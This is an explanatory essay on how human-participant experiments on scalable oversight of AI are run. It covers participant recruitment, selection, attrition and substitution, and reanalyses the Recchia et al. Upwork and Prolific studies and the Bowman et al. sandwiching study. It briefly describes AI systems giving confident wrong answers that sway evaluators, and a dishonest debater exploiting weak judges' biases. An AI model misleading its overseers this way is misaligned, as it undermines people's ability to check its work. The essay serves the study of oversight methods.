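# Freelance crowdworkers as participants in studies of human oversight of AI

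## How oversight experiments work and who takes part in them

Scalable oversight is the search for ways that judges can reliably evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers train language models partly by having people grade their outputs and adjusting the models to produce outputs that get higher grades. This works as long as people can tell a good output from a bad one. Once a model surpasses its graders in law or medicine, they can give a high grade to a wrong answer that sounds right, and training then reinforces such answers. Researchers have proposed several remedies, including debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Whether any remedy works depends partly on how people behave, so researchers run experiments with human participants.

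Participants in oversight experiments are often crowdworkers, people who do paid online tasks through a platform. Some are freelancers, who work under individual contracts and usually for longer. Researchers may pick participants who did well earlier (selection), some participants may leave before the end (attrition), and some may pass the work to another person or to an AI system (substitution). Each of these problems can change a finding, in ways that depend on the experiment's design.

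### One question from start to finish

The evaluator, usually called the judge in debate experiments, is the participant who decides whether an AI output is right. She should not be able to answer the question alone, but the experimenters must already know the answer so that they can score participants. This is slightly awkward because the methods are meant for questions that nobody can answer independently. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an early call for such experiments, adds that the false answer must be plausible and that the judge must have some facts to check.

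Here is an invented question. A boat owner in England offers to sell his boat for £5,000 and promises to keep the offer open until Friday, but the buyer gives nothing in return for the promise. On Wednesday he tells her the offer is off. Can she still bind him by accepting on Thursday? Answer A is yes, because he promised. Answer B is no, because such a promise is not binding in English law. B is right, but someone without legal training could easily lean towards A.

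The evaluator first guesses alone, putting 60% on A and 40% on B. Then she reads the AI's answer, which wrongly picks A and defends it with a confident paragraph about keeping one's word. She moves to 80% on A. To check the answer, she searches the web for twenty minutes. The first useful page is an American one about merchants whose written offers must stay open, which seems to support the AI, but a later page on English law supports B. She finishes with 70% on B.

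Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used much the same sequence, with questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. They told evaluators that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They counted an answer as correct if the final probability on the right option was above 50%, so the evaluator in the example scores a full point. They also used log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability on the right option. Log-odds reflect the evaluator's confidence as well as the side chosen. For the boat question, *p* goes from 0.40 to 0.20 to 0.70, and the log-odds go from −0.41 to −1.39 to 0.85, a gain of about 1.25 from first guess to last. A probability of 0 or 100% would give an infinite value, so they limited probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

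Researchers use many evaluators and questions to test an oversight protocol, which is a fixed procedure that sets what an evaluator sees, may ask and may consult before judging an AI output. The example follows a protocol called open consultancy, with web research added. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it chooses, and the evaluator decides whether to accept it. To find out whether an addition helps, researchers randomly divide evaluators into groups. One group follows the protocol as described, while the other might also read the AI's best case for the opposite answer. The researchers then compare the two groups' average accuracy.

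Protocols can differ in small ways. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked factual claims saw one of eight selections from an AI's output, which could include its searches, evidence and reasoning. Some researchers have the same people work first with the AI and then without it, instead of using separate groups.

The comparison also needs a lower baseline, which is the accuracy of an evaluator who shows deference by accepting every answer without judging it independently. In open consultancy, her accuracy equals the AI's. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was right 75% of the time, so a protocol that leaves evaluators at 75% is no better than blind trust. Many debate experiments instead use plain consultancy as the baseline. The researchers assign the AI to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so blind trust scores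 50%. This design helps the statistics because the AI is wrong as often as it is right. But it removes the situation that worries Recchia and colleagues, where the evaluator has good reason to think that the AI is usually right.

### Why the evaluator matters more than a survey respondent

In an opinion survey, the researcher wants the respondent's own view. Careless respondents add noise, and one kind of person may be overrepresented in the sample. Pollsters can often correct for overrepresentation by weighting, because a census gives the true shares of age groups and regions. Researchers running an oversight experiment have no census of the people who will spend twenty minutes checking a claim about contract law, so they can't weight for that willingness in the same way.

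An oversight protocol works through the evaluator, so her effort and skill are part of what the experiment measures. Suppose that a protocol lets diligent evaluators catch 40% of the AI's errors and never leads them to reject a right answer. If the AI is right 75% of the time, diligent evaluators reach 85%, since they recover 10 of the 25 points that the AI loses. Evaluators who simply defer to the AI stay at 75% under any protocol. If half of the group defers, the group's average is 80%, and the measured benefit falls from 10 points to 5. Detecting an effect half the size takes roughly four times as many participants. The researchers may well report that the protocol does nothing, even though it helps evaluators who make an effort.

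Participants can also be too skilled. Someone who once studied law can answer the boat question unaided, so her correct answer is no evidence that the protocol works. Researchers therefore look for people who are careful but don't know the subject. However, carefulness and specialist knowledge may well go together, so selecting for careful people can also let in people who know the subject.

The quality of the judge might even decide whether a protocol helps or harms. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could help strong judges get past their own biases but let a dishonest debater exploit the biases of weak ones. Debate would then work only with judges above some threshold of ability. The paper presents this threshold as an intuition, and it may be wrong. If it is right, two well-run experiments on the same protocol could reach opposite conclusions because the researchers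 hired different judges.

### Where researchers find evaluators

Researchers who need many people for a short task recruit them through a platform such as Prolific. According to Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack*, the company's own account of its safeguards, it invites 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass its entry checks, or about 7% of the list. Applicants show a government identity document and record a live video selfie. Prolific later runs occasional short face scans to confirm that the account's owner is completing the submissions. These scans take place outside studies, so they cannot confirm who is taking part in any particular study.

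Researchers see none of these documents. They know a participant by a Prolific ID, and Prolific forbids them to ask for names or addresses. They can filter participants, most often by approval rate, the share of a person's past submissions that researchers accepted. Recchia and colleagues required a rate of at least 97% for the first of their two studies. The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) required a rate of 100% and fluent English. It paid $4.50 for an expected fifteen minutes, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. Prolific sets a minimum of $8 or £6 an hour. It also charges researchers a third on top of what they pay participants, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors.

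When someone drops out of a study, Prolific tries to find a replacement at once, so the study can end with exactly the planned number of participants however many have left. In the mock-juror study, the researchers encouraged people who struggled with the skills questions to leave. Replacing them would have skewed the sample towards people who found the questions easier.

Amazon Mechanical Turk offered a looser version of the same service until it closed permanently on 30 September 2026, as Amazon's *FAQs* confirm. Its rules still matter because older studies recruited there. To register, a worker gave Amazon a name, an email address and a country of residence, then waited for the company to review the request. Researchers set the pay themselves, and a typical task paid a few cents, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk*. Amazon charged a 20% fee on top of that pay, and a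 further 20% for tasks with ten or more assignments, according to its *Pricing*. Screening again relied mostly on past approvals. Workshop notes from the Community Data Science Collective recommend requiring an approval rate of 95% and at least 1,000 approved assignments. Researchers were drawn to the service's speed, since hundreds of workers could take up parts of a project at the same time.

Neither platform is an obvious place to find people for many hours of careful checking. Recchia and colleagues suspected that their Prolific participants varied in commitment, and that a median of seven minutes per question was too little. For their second study, with 106 evaluators over several weeks, they used Upwork, a marketplace where clients hire freelancers by individual contract. They drew on English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a screening task, a short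 version of the work used to decide whom to invite to the main study. This selection was far more personal than filtering by approval rate, because a project manager or the lead researcher had to judge that each freelancer had done the task promptly, co-operatively and with commitment.

Hiring freelancers is far more expensive than recruiting through Prolific. The freelancers earned $17.50 per completed question, or $840 for all 48, while each Prolific participant in the first study received £18.16 for four questions and some tests. In return, the researchers could ask freelancers for a screen recording and about twenty minutes of web research per question, or some sixteen hours in total. The recording documents the research well but does not necessarily identify who did it, and the study's terms allowed freelancers to pass the work to someone else.

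Researchers can also leave recruiting and managing participants to a data-labelling firm, a company that recruits people to produce and grade training data for AI developers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, hired ten people through one such firm, Surge AI, for a "sandwiching" experiment, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Surge's specialists handled qualification, training and payment, at a minimum of $20 an hour for active work. Each participant answered every question in the assigned task, because the researchers preferred good work from a few people to a large sample. The researchers thank all ten by name in the paper. The drawback of using a firm is that it does much of the selection before the researchers meet anyone.

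These categories overlap. Mint, for example, lists Prolific with Scale AI and Mercor among the companies that now recruit people to train AI models. For the reader of a study, the label matters less than how the researchers chose people and kept track of who did the work.

### Internal and external validity

Internal validity concerns whether the protocol caused a difference between groups. Random assignment is the main protection, because it leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start. Raters may also perform differently at another time of day or in another week, so *Human-AI Complementarity* ran its baseline again when it tested new forms of assistance.

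External validity concerns whether the difference would hold for the other evaluators the reader wants to know about. A finding about Prolific crowdworkers may or may not carry over to the trained staff an AI company would employ to check a powerful model. Even if an experiment's internal validity is beyond reproach, a company might learn little from it about its own staff.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a guide to human evaluation in computer vision, draws on an earlier list of ten hazards in online studies. The list includes self-selection, dropout and participants who misrepresent themselves. The problems that concern oversight experiments are similar to these three.

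Selection means the people in a study differ from those it is meant to represent, because of how researchers chose them or who volunteered. Selection before random assignment leaves the groups comparable but threatens external validity, because both groups consist of unusual people. How serious this is depends on whom the study is meant to represent. If companies would screen their own overseers just as strictly, a screened sample may be a better guide than a random one.

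Attrition is the loss of participants after they enrol and before they supply outcome data. If the rate of leaving or the kind of person who leaves differs between groups, the attrition is differential and threatens internal validity. Attrition can threaten external validity even when both groups lose similar people at the same rate.

Substitution means that someone or something other than the enrolled participant does the work. It threatens external validity because the results come from an evaluator whom the researchers did not recruit and may know nothing about. It also threatens internal validity if it is more common under one protocol than the other.

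## An Upwork study of 106 evaluators over several weeks

Recchia and colleagues reported selection, attrition and substitution in their Upwork study, which tested whether evaluators judge an AI's answers better when the AI also suggests what to look up. The suggestions made no clear difference. Evaluators who received them finished at 73% accuracy and the others at 74%, both slightly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every answer the AI gave.

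The researchers mostly favour the obvious explanation, that the evaluators trusted the AI too much. But evaluators who barely tried, or who secretly asked another chatbot, would have produced about the same result. Its meaning therefore depends on who the evaluators were and how they spent those weeks.

### The Prolific study that came first

The researchers started with a shorter experiment on Prolific. Bowman and colleagues had reported that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone, although a reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues suggests that the participants often answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. For the Prolific experiment, the researchers picked subjects that few participants would know. The 192 participants each answered four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban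 grammar. They could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but were not allowed to search the web. Half of them also saw two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

GPT-3.5's first answer was right for three of each participant's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who saw both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned test found no significant benefit from the arguments. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong.

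Participants scored 71%. They overruled the model quite often, and lost more correct answers by doing so than they gained. The model gave 192 wrong answers, one per participant, and participants still got 72 of those questions right. If they had also accepted all 576 of its right answers, they would have scored 84%, so they must have rejected about 100 of them.

Good judgement doesn't explain all of the 72 successes either. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers prepared the questions. Four participants seem to have picked the right answer by mistake, six learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by asking an outside source. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several lines of questioning.

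The researchers' preregistration, a plan published before the data came in, limited the study to people who had already taken a test of logical reasoning. It excluded anyone with professional experience in medicine or law, or any experience with Lojban. The researchers ran a 20-person pilot on these terms, but they report that attrition among people who had taken the test was "extremely high", without giving a figure. As the preregistration allowed, they then opened the study to any Prolific user in the United Kingdom with a suitable computer and a 97% approval rate, and put the reasoning tests at the end.

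Dropping the restriction probably made the sample less unusual, since people who return for a second study are likely to be more persistent than those who don't. It also let in doctors and lawyers, but either there must have been few of them or their expertise must have helped little, because participants did only slightly better than chance before they consulted the model.

Effort was a bigger worry. The researchers told participants in the tutorial that ten minutes or a bit more was a suitable time for a hard question, and that they might well need it. The median was seven minutes, even though the researchers had excluded and replaced anyone who averaged under two. Low pay is not an obvious explanation. Going by the median times for the tutorial, questions and tests, the £18.16 fee covered a little over an hour of work, so the hourly rate was nearly three times Prolific's minimum in pounds.

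Because of this, the researchers could not tell whether the paired arguments were unhelpful or participants had barely used them. Participants also had no source outside the conversation for checking the model's claims. For the main study, the researchers therefore wanted "more committed participants", who would have more time and could search the web.

### Choosing and instructing the freelancers

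The researchers don't say how many people did the screening task on Upwork, or how many they then rejected as not timely, committed or co-operative enough. The finding would apply to a rather different population if they rejected most of the pool than if they rejected only a handful.

Recchia and colleagues mention the judgement of commitment only in the extended version of the paper. In the shorter AAAI conference text, they state that the freelancers had done a miniature version of the task and refer readers to the extended version for other details of the method. They also disclose only in the extended version that they permitted substitution and that at least one participant delegated the work to someone else. A reader of the conference text alone would assume that the people who passed the screening task did the work themselves.

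This selection probably had mixed effects. Careful workers should make better use of research suggestions, so screening for commitment should bring out any benefit. Screening for co-operation might do the opposite if it favours people who tend to go along with what they are told, including by an AI. This is speculation, and the study had no unscreened group that could test it.

The freelancers were well educated. Of the 107 people who gave their qualifications, 88 had at least a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and 48 had a postgraduate degree. These figures include ten people in a separate group who worked without AI. Sixteen people reported professional experience in medicine and ten in law. This time, the researchers asked about such experience instead of planning to exclude people who had it. Experience in a field had no significant association with performance, even though half of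 the questions were on law and a quarter on surgery.

Each freelancer received the same 48 questions in random order, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers altered the law and surgery questions so that searching the web for their wording would not bring up the originals. As in the boat example, freelancers used a slider to give their probabilities before reading the AI's answer, after reading it, and after researching the question online. They were not supposed to use ChatGPT or other generative AI.

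The AI was a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and the Prolific study used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Both are several generations old. The researchers chose the questions to produce the 75% figure and could choose harder ones for a newer model, so the models' age matters less for that figure. But people might treat the longer, more polished answers of current models differently.

Half of the freelancers, the intervention group, also saw "guidelines", which were six research questions from GPT-4. In one item, evaluators had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, and the two options differed in a single verb. The guidelines gave high priority to looking up both verbs and lower priority to checking several points of grammar.

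That advice seems sensible, but many of the other guidelines were poor. The researchers showed experts the guidelines for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong. On average, the experts thought 39% of the guidelines would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, rising to only 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Even a diligent evaluator could therefore have spent much of her twenty minutes on something irrelevant, which is a reason to expect a small effect whatever the freelancers were like.

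### Two waves with different pay and instructions

For logistical reasons, the researchers planned to run the study in two waves of 70 and 36 people, each divided randomly between the two groups. Only 67 people completed wave 1, so they recruited 39 for wave 2 to reach the planned total of 106. They don't report which groups the three missing people came from, but losing three of 70 leaves fairly little room for bias.

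They also thought the wave 1 instructions and incentives were inadequate, so they changed both. Wave 1 freelancers could add $100 to their basic pay of $840 by explaining their reasoning in writing. Wave 2 freelancers earned the same basic pay, plus $20 for reading the instructions and $15 for each correct answer, but had to explain their reasoning without extra pay. The extended version states that 45 questions were eligible for the $15 bonus but does not account for the other three.

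The bonus gave evaluators less reason to check the AI's answers than its size suggests. An evaluator who accepted every answer would have collected about $500 of the possible $675. Catching every error without rejecting any right answers would have earned her only about $170 more. Over the suggested research time of about sixteen hours, even perfect work paid only around $10 an hour more than accepting every answer, and realistic work would have added much less. The researchers describe the incentives as substantial, which is true of the total but not of the part that depended on checking the AI.

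Several instructions also changed, including when freelancers started their twenty-minute timer. In wave 1, they started it before opening the question. In wave 2, they started it after reading the question, the AI's answer and any guidelines. This could matter quite a lot, because only the intervention group had guidelines to read. That group therefore had less time for research than the other group in wave 1, but equal time in wave 2.

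In wave 1, freelancers who reached a firm conclusion early were supposed to spend the remaining minutes checking other claims in the AI's answer. Those in wave 2 could stop at that point, and they could also go beyond twenty minutes, though few did.

### The results by wave

The researchers compared the groups on accuracy, on the log-odds evaluators finally gave the right answer, and on the gain in those log-odds from first guess to last.

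| Measure | Wave | With guidelines | Without guidelines | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Both | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| | 1 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.027 |
| | 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Final log-odds | Both | 1.15 | 1.31 | 0.13 |
| | 1 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 0.029 |
| | 2 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Gain in log-odds | Both | 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.09 |
| | 1 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.018 |
| | 2 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 0.87 |

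The combined accuracy result is more informative than the usual "no significant difference". The researchers made the study large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, or four more correct answers out of 48. If the two groups were equal in size, the published figures give a 95% interval for the effect from roughly three points worse to one point better, well short of an eight-point improvement.

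Low effort alone could hardly have reduced an eight-point benefit from the guidelines to an average of one point, which is about the largest benefit consistent with the data. If the guidelines gave diligent evaluators the full eight points and did nothing for anybody else, only about one evaluator in eight could have been diligent, even though the researchers had screened for diligence. But low effort could have reduced a true benefit of two points to one, if half of the evaluators had made no effort.

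A second planned analysis looks worse for the guidelines. Recchia and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the individual answers and found that the intervention group gained 0.16 less in log-odds (p = 0.010). This p-value is probably too small, because the model allows for some evaluators being better than others overall, but not for some gaining more than others between first guess and last. Evaluators' average gains had a standard deviation of about 0.5 in each group. Comparing those averages, which takes this variation into account, gives the p-value of 0.09 in the table.

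Another drawback of average log-odds is that they can rise with confidence alone. Consider an evaluator who always sides with the AI. If she puts 75% on each of its answers, her average log-odds on the right option are 0.55. If she puts 99% on each, they rise to 2.30, although she knows no more about law or surgery. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from a difference in confidence. However, the intervention group moved less towards the AI's answer when it was right but no less when it was wrong, so the guidelines may have made people doubt good answers without helping them spot bad ones.

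#### Do the waves really differ?

Testing whether the guidelines' effect differed between waves requires comparing the two effects directly. The guidelines appear to do harm in wave 1 and none in wave 2, but a significant result in one wave and a non-significant result in the other can easily arise when the true effect is the same in both.

For final log-odds, the effect was 1.05 − 1.33 = −0.28 in wave 1 and 1.32 − 1.27 = 0.05 in wave 2, a gap of 0.33. The standard deviations were 0.47 and 0.53 in wave 1, and 0.56 and 0.64 in wave 2. If each wave divided evenly, with 33.5 people per group in wave 1 and 19.5 in wave 2, the standard error of the gap is

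√(0.47²/33.5 + 0.53²/33.5 + 0.56²/19.5 + 0.64²/19.5) ≈ 0.23.

The gap between the waves is about 1.4 times its standard error, for a p-value of roughly 0.15. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with no difference and also with a large one. The result is almost the same for the gain in log-odds. For accuracy, the gap is three or four points, with a standard error of about two, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a difference but still not statistically significant. The accuracy calculation can't be more exact because the means were published to only two decimal places.

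The three significant results in wave 1 all come from the same people's final answers, so a chance imbalance in one measure would tend to show up in the others, and the results should not count as three separate pieces of evidence. The researchers label the separate analyses of the waves as exploratory. The difference in accuracy was also small, at two points out of 100, or about one question out of 48.

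#### Why the cause would still be unclear

Even if the waves did differ, the study could not show why, because the bonus, the timer, the rule about finishing early and the written explanations all changed together, and the participants were different. The researchers suggest that the bonus and the permission to take longer may have encouraged more thorough research in both groups, which could have masked any harm from the guidelines. But the group without guidelines scored 74% in both waves, so there is no sign that the bonus made those evaluators more accurate. Only the intervention group improved, from 72% to 75%. The timer change fits this pattern somewhat better, because it gave both groups more time for research but the intervention group, which also had the guidelines to read, gained more. The pattern could also be due to chance.

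Random assignment of the bonus would have helped. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) used such a design in a study where participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. The researchers varied whether people who flagged an error also had to type in the correct figure, which made disagreeing with the AI more work, and whether participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Because they varied both within one experiment, they can separate the effect of effort from that of money, whereas Recchia and colleagues changed the pay only when they moved on to new people.

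### Several ways to score 75%

The AI was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so freelancers who worked very differently could all score 36. One might read the AI's answers, search honestly for twenty minutes, fail to understand the law and decide that the AI is probably right. Another might leave a few browser tabs open while doing something else, then move the slider to the AI's answer. A third might search well enough to catch four of the AI's twelve errors but wrongly reject four of its right answers.

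Copying from another AI would have produced much the same score at the time. Wave 1 probably began in late 2023, since its instructions mention a link sent on 30 November and forbid the use of the chatbot Bard, which Google renamed in February 2024. The best chatbot a freelancer was likely to have was GPT-4 itself. The researchers had picked the questions so that GPT-4 got 75% of them right, and it would often have repeated the same errors. A weaker chatbot might have scored lower. If someone repeated the study now with the old GPT-4 answers, copying would be easier to notice, because a current model would probably score well above 75%.

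If the freelancers honestly deferred, the result is a finding about oversight, and it suggests that trained staff who lack expert knowledge might do the same. If they made little effort, the result is mainly a finding about paid online work, and better management might fix the problem. If they copied from a chatbot, the study partly measured how well one AI checks another. A company can't tell from accuracy alone which of these problems to expect.

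The standard deviation of evaluators' scores was four points without the guidelines and six with them. If everyone had accepted every answer, everyone would have scored exactly 75%. If each evaluator had an independent 74% chance on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points. The scores without guidelines were therefore more alike than that model predicts. Shared reliance on the AI would explain this, but so would the fact that everyone had the same easy and hard questions.

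#### Ten people without AI

The researchers also recruited ten people who did the task with web searches alone. They averaged 73%, about the same as the evaluators with AI. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers were worthless. With a standard deviation of twelve points, the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%. The researchers had not preregistered this group. They also had not assigned people to it at random, so its members may have differed from the other evaluators to begin with.

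Scores among the ten varied widely. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone in it. Seeing the AI's answer may have raised the scores of weak evaluators and lowered those of strong ones, leaving most of them near 75%. If so, deferring to the AI made the strong evaluators less accurate, which the averages don't show.

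The two top scores are also hard to explain by copying, since someone who copied from GPT-4 would have scored about 75%, not 90%. At least some people could evidently beat the AI on these questions by searching the web, although it is unclear whether they were unusually diligent, unusually able or already knew some of the answers.

### What the other evidence can settle

Evaluators in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their web research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. For example, an evaluator who confirms three minor claims in an answer may feel surer of its conclusion, even though a fourth claim is wrong.

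The rise in confidence is evidence that not every evaluator set the slider after reading the AI's answer and left it there, since a group that did so would show no change. But confidence would also rise among evaluators who stopped at the first web page that agreed with the AI, or who asked ChatGPT and received the same wrong answer. Someone who did no research might also move the slider up a little to make the recording look right. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation for the rise, but the rise doesn't rule out these others.

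The questions may partly explain this result. The twelve wrong answers came from questions that had been too hard for GPT-4, which was trained on a great deal of web text. Ordinary web pages may well mislead a layperson on the same questions. An evaluator could then search without bias and still become more convinced of the wrong answer.

There is better evidence that the group as a whole was not deferring blindly. Evaluators moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, and the difference was highly significant. Uniform acceptance would not produce this difference, so at least some evaluators must have used their own knowledge or research to help tell right answers from wrong ones. It is unclear how many did, because a diligent minority could produce the whole difference.

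#### The written summaries

The most direct evidence of honest deference comes from the freelancers' own explanations. One wrote that a legal question had been hard to understand and that "more often than not, AI is correct". Another had followed all the guidelines, found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI's answer, and concluded that it must be right. Both were wrong, but their reasoning was understandable, because the researchers had told them that the AI was correct most of the time.

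The slips in spelling and grammar are weak evidence that people typed these accounts themselves. It is less clear how common such reasoning was, because the researchers call it a common theme but give no count, and they chose the published examples from cases where confidence in a wrong answer had risen. In wave 1 the summaries were optional, so they came from people willing to do extra writing for $100. A freelancer who had done very little research could still write that it had turned up nothing against the AI.

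#### The screen recordings

The recordings could also show how long a freelancer actually searched, whether she read the pages she opened, and whether she visited a chatbot. But someone would have to watch them. With 106 people and 48 questions, there should be about 5,100 recordings, or about 1,700 hours of video at twenty minutes each.

The extended version has an appendix on the recordings, but it does not report an audit of this kind. The researchers wanted to turn the videos into text to train a language model on the best evaluators' methods. They annotated three videos by hand and built software to list what happened in each. At most 37% of the events it listed were correct, and it found at most 30% of the real ones. A later version used a newer OpenAI model to read the screen and seemed much better, but the researchers did not test it formally. They then trained a model on 72 records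 of research by the two top scorers in the group without AI, and it did no better than the same model without that training.

None of this was meant to check whether freelancers had followed the rules. But the later software extracted the addresses of the web pages they visited, so the researchers could in principle have searched these for chatbots. They don't report doing so. They also don't report how much time freelancers actually spent, except that few in wave 2 went beyond twenty minutes.

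Watching 300 randomly chosen recordings would have taken about 100 hours and given a useful estimate of chatbot use. If none of them showed a chatbot, visible use would very probably have been below 1% of all recordings. Hidden use could have been more common, because a screen recording does not show what someone does on a phone.

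## A ten-person study that set aside its two best participants

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues followed a much more hopeful result, which Bowman and colleagues published in November 2022. That result covers only eight of the ten participants because the researchers excluded the person with the best unaided score in each of two groups.

The researchers set aside the two best participants because their design only works with evaluators who know less than the model. In most experiments, dropping the best performers would be hard to defend.

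### What sandwiching requires

In a sandwiching experiment, the model is more capable than the evaluators but less capable than the experts. The evaluators try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who check the results only at the end. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no medical training trying to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. A method that works for them might also work for people overseeing a model that surpasses every expert, when nobody could do the final check.

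The experiment simplified this setup. Evaluators could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Five people worked on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other five worked on QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question. The model had the whole text, so the time limit put participants at a disadvantage.

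Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, so practice would have raised the unaided scores and made the model look less helpful. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, but the researchers thought all ten made a serious effort. Each participant sent them several pages of questions and comments.

Participants saw the correct answer after every question, although someone overseeing a truly superior model wouldn't have access to it. The researchers showed them the answers so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Participants don't seem to have learned much, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

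| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and a second model picked the version it rated highest. Participants working with the model scored about ten points higher than this method on both tasks. They also scored higher than they had unaided, by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The researchers also mention a gain of "up to 36 points", but that figure is for the combined votes of the four QuALITY participants, which rose from 50% to 86%.

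Even after the two best were excluded, the remaining participants scored the same on MMLU as the model did when asked directly. The model scored slightly higher only with more elaborate prompting.

### Why the researchers left two people out

The excluded person in the MMLU group scored 84% without help, while the other four averaged 57%. In the QuALITY group, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants also beat the model's best score, and Bowman and colleagues argue that including them would probably have violated the assumption that participants lack something the model can supply.

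Luck can't explain scores this high. On 100 questions, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about five points, and these two people scored 27 and 40 points above the others. The researchers say they cannot fully rule out some form of cheating. The rules for the unaided questions forbade web searches, but similar exam questions are fairly common online, so someone could have looked up the answers. The QuALITY score is also surprising, since reading an entire story in five minutes means reading 1,000 words a minute. But from their other dealings with the two, the researchers believed that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

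Either explanation supports leaving these two people out of this experiment, but the next one should be planned differently depending on which is true. If the two were honest, a firm that recruits careful workers will keep supplying people who know too much. If they cheated, the researchers need better monitoring. Excluding people for high scores would also miss anyone who cheated and still scored low.

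#### How much the exclusion changed the results

If the researchers had kept everyone, the unaided average would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. The published results leave out the two excluded people's scores with the model, so the effect on the average gain depends on what we assume those scores were. If the model had neither helped nor hurt them, the gain would have been 15 points on MMLU instead of 18, and 23 on QuALITY instead of 28. To eliminate the MMLU gain, the person excluded from the MMLU results would have had to fall from 84% to about 11% when given the model.

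Excluding the two best participants probably overstates how much the model helped people and slightly understates how far people with the model outperformed the model alone. If the two scored as well with the model as without it, including them would have raised the assisted averages by about two points, to 77% and 79%. The comparison with the model alone is arguably more important for oversight, since it shows whether people did better than they would have by deferring to the model.

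### Selecting on performance in either direction

An invented example shows how much the choice of participants can matter. Five people answer questions with and without an AI that scores 66% on its own.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 74 | 24 |
| Ben | 54 | 75 | 21 |
| Carla | 58 | 76 | 18 |
| David | 62 | 77 | 15 |
| Eve | 86 | 88 | 2 |
| **Average of all five** | **62** | **78** | **16** |
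| **Average without Eve** | **56** | **75.5** | **19.5** |
| **Average of David and Eve** | **74** | **82.5** | **8.5** |

The last three rows use the same answers and differ only in which participants are included. Dropping Eve lowers the unaided baseline by six points but the assisted average by only 2.5, so the gain rises from 16 points to 19.5. A researcher who included only David and Eve would find a gain of 8.5 points and might conclude that the AI is of little use, even though that pair has the largest lead over the AI alone, at 16.5 points.

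Dropping Eve keeps the gap in knowledge that sandwiching needs, but it limits the result to people who would do worse than the AI alone. A company might well want to hire Eve, who scored 84%, and the study doesn't show whether the model would have helped or misled her. Bowman and colleagues call the selection effect in their own study "real but unavoidable" and note that it made it harder to observe cases where the model's help did nothing for a participant.

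The choice of model also affects whom a researcher has to exclude. Someone who scores 84% knows too much to oversee a model that scores 66%, but would be a suitable evaluator for one that scores 95%. As models improve, researchers need to exclude fewer people for this reason.

#### Admitting only the best

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes selecting in the other direction, by searching for "superjudges", people who are exceptionally good at telling which side of a debate is honest. The idea is modelled on Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. The paper argues that oversight research can select participants more freely than most social science because it aims to build a method that works rather than describe how people ordinarily behave. Researchers may therefore train judges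 and remove those who give poor data, as long as the filter doesn't introduce too much bias.

That seems right for a company choosing its overseers, but only if it selects for the right ability. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes the ability to judge arguments from knowledge of the subject. Exam scores earned without AI help mostly measure knowledge, so selecting on them would fill an experiment with people who don't need the AI.

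Selecting for diligence, as Recchia and colleagues did on Upwork, avoids some of this but can also close the gap between evaluators and the model, because a diligent person who is allowed to search the web can find many of the answers alone. In that study, a rule excluding anyone who beat the model would have removed the two top scorers from the group without AI.

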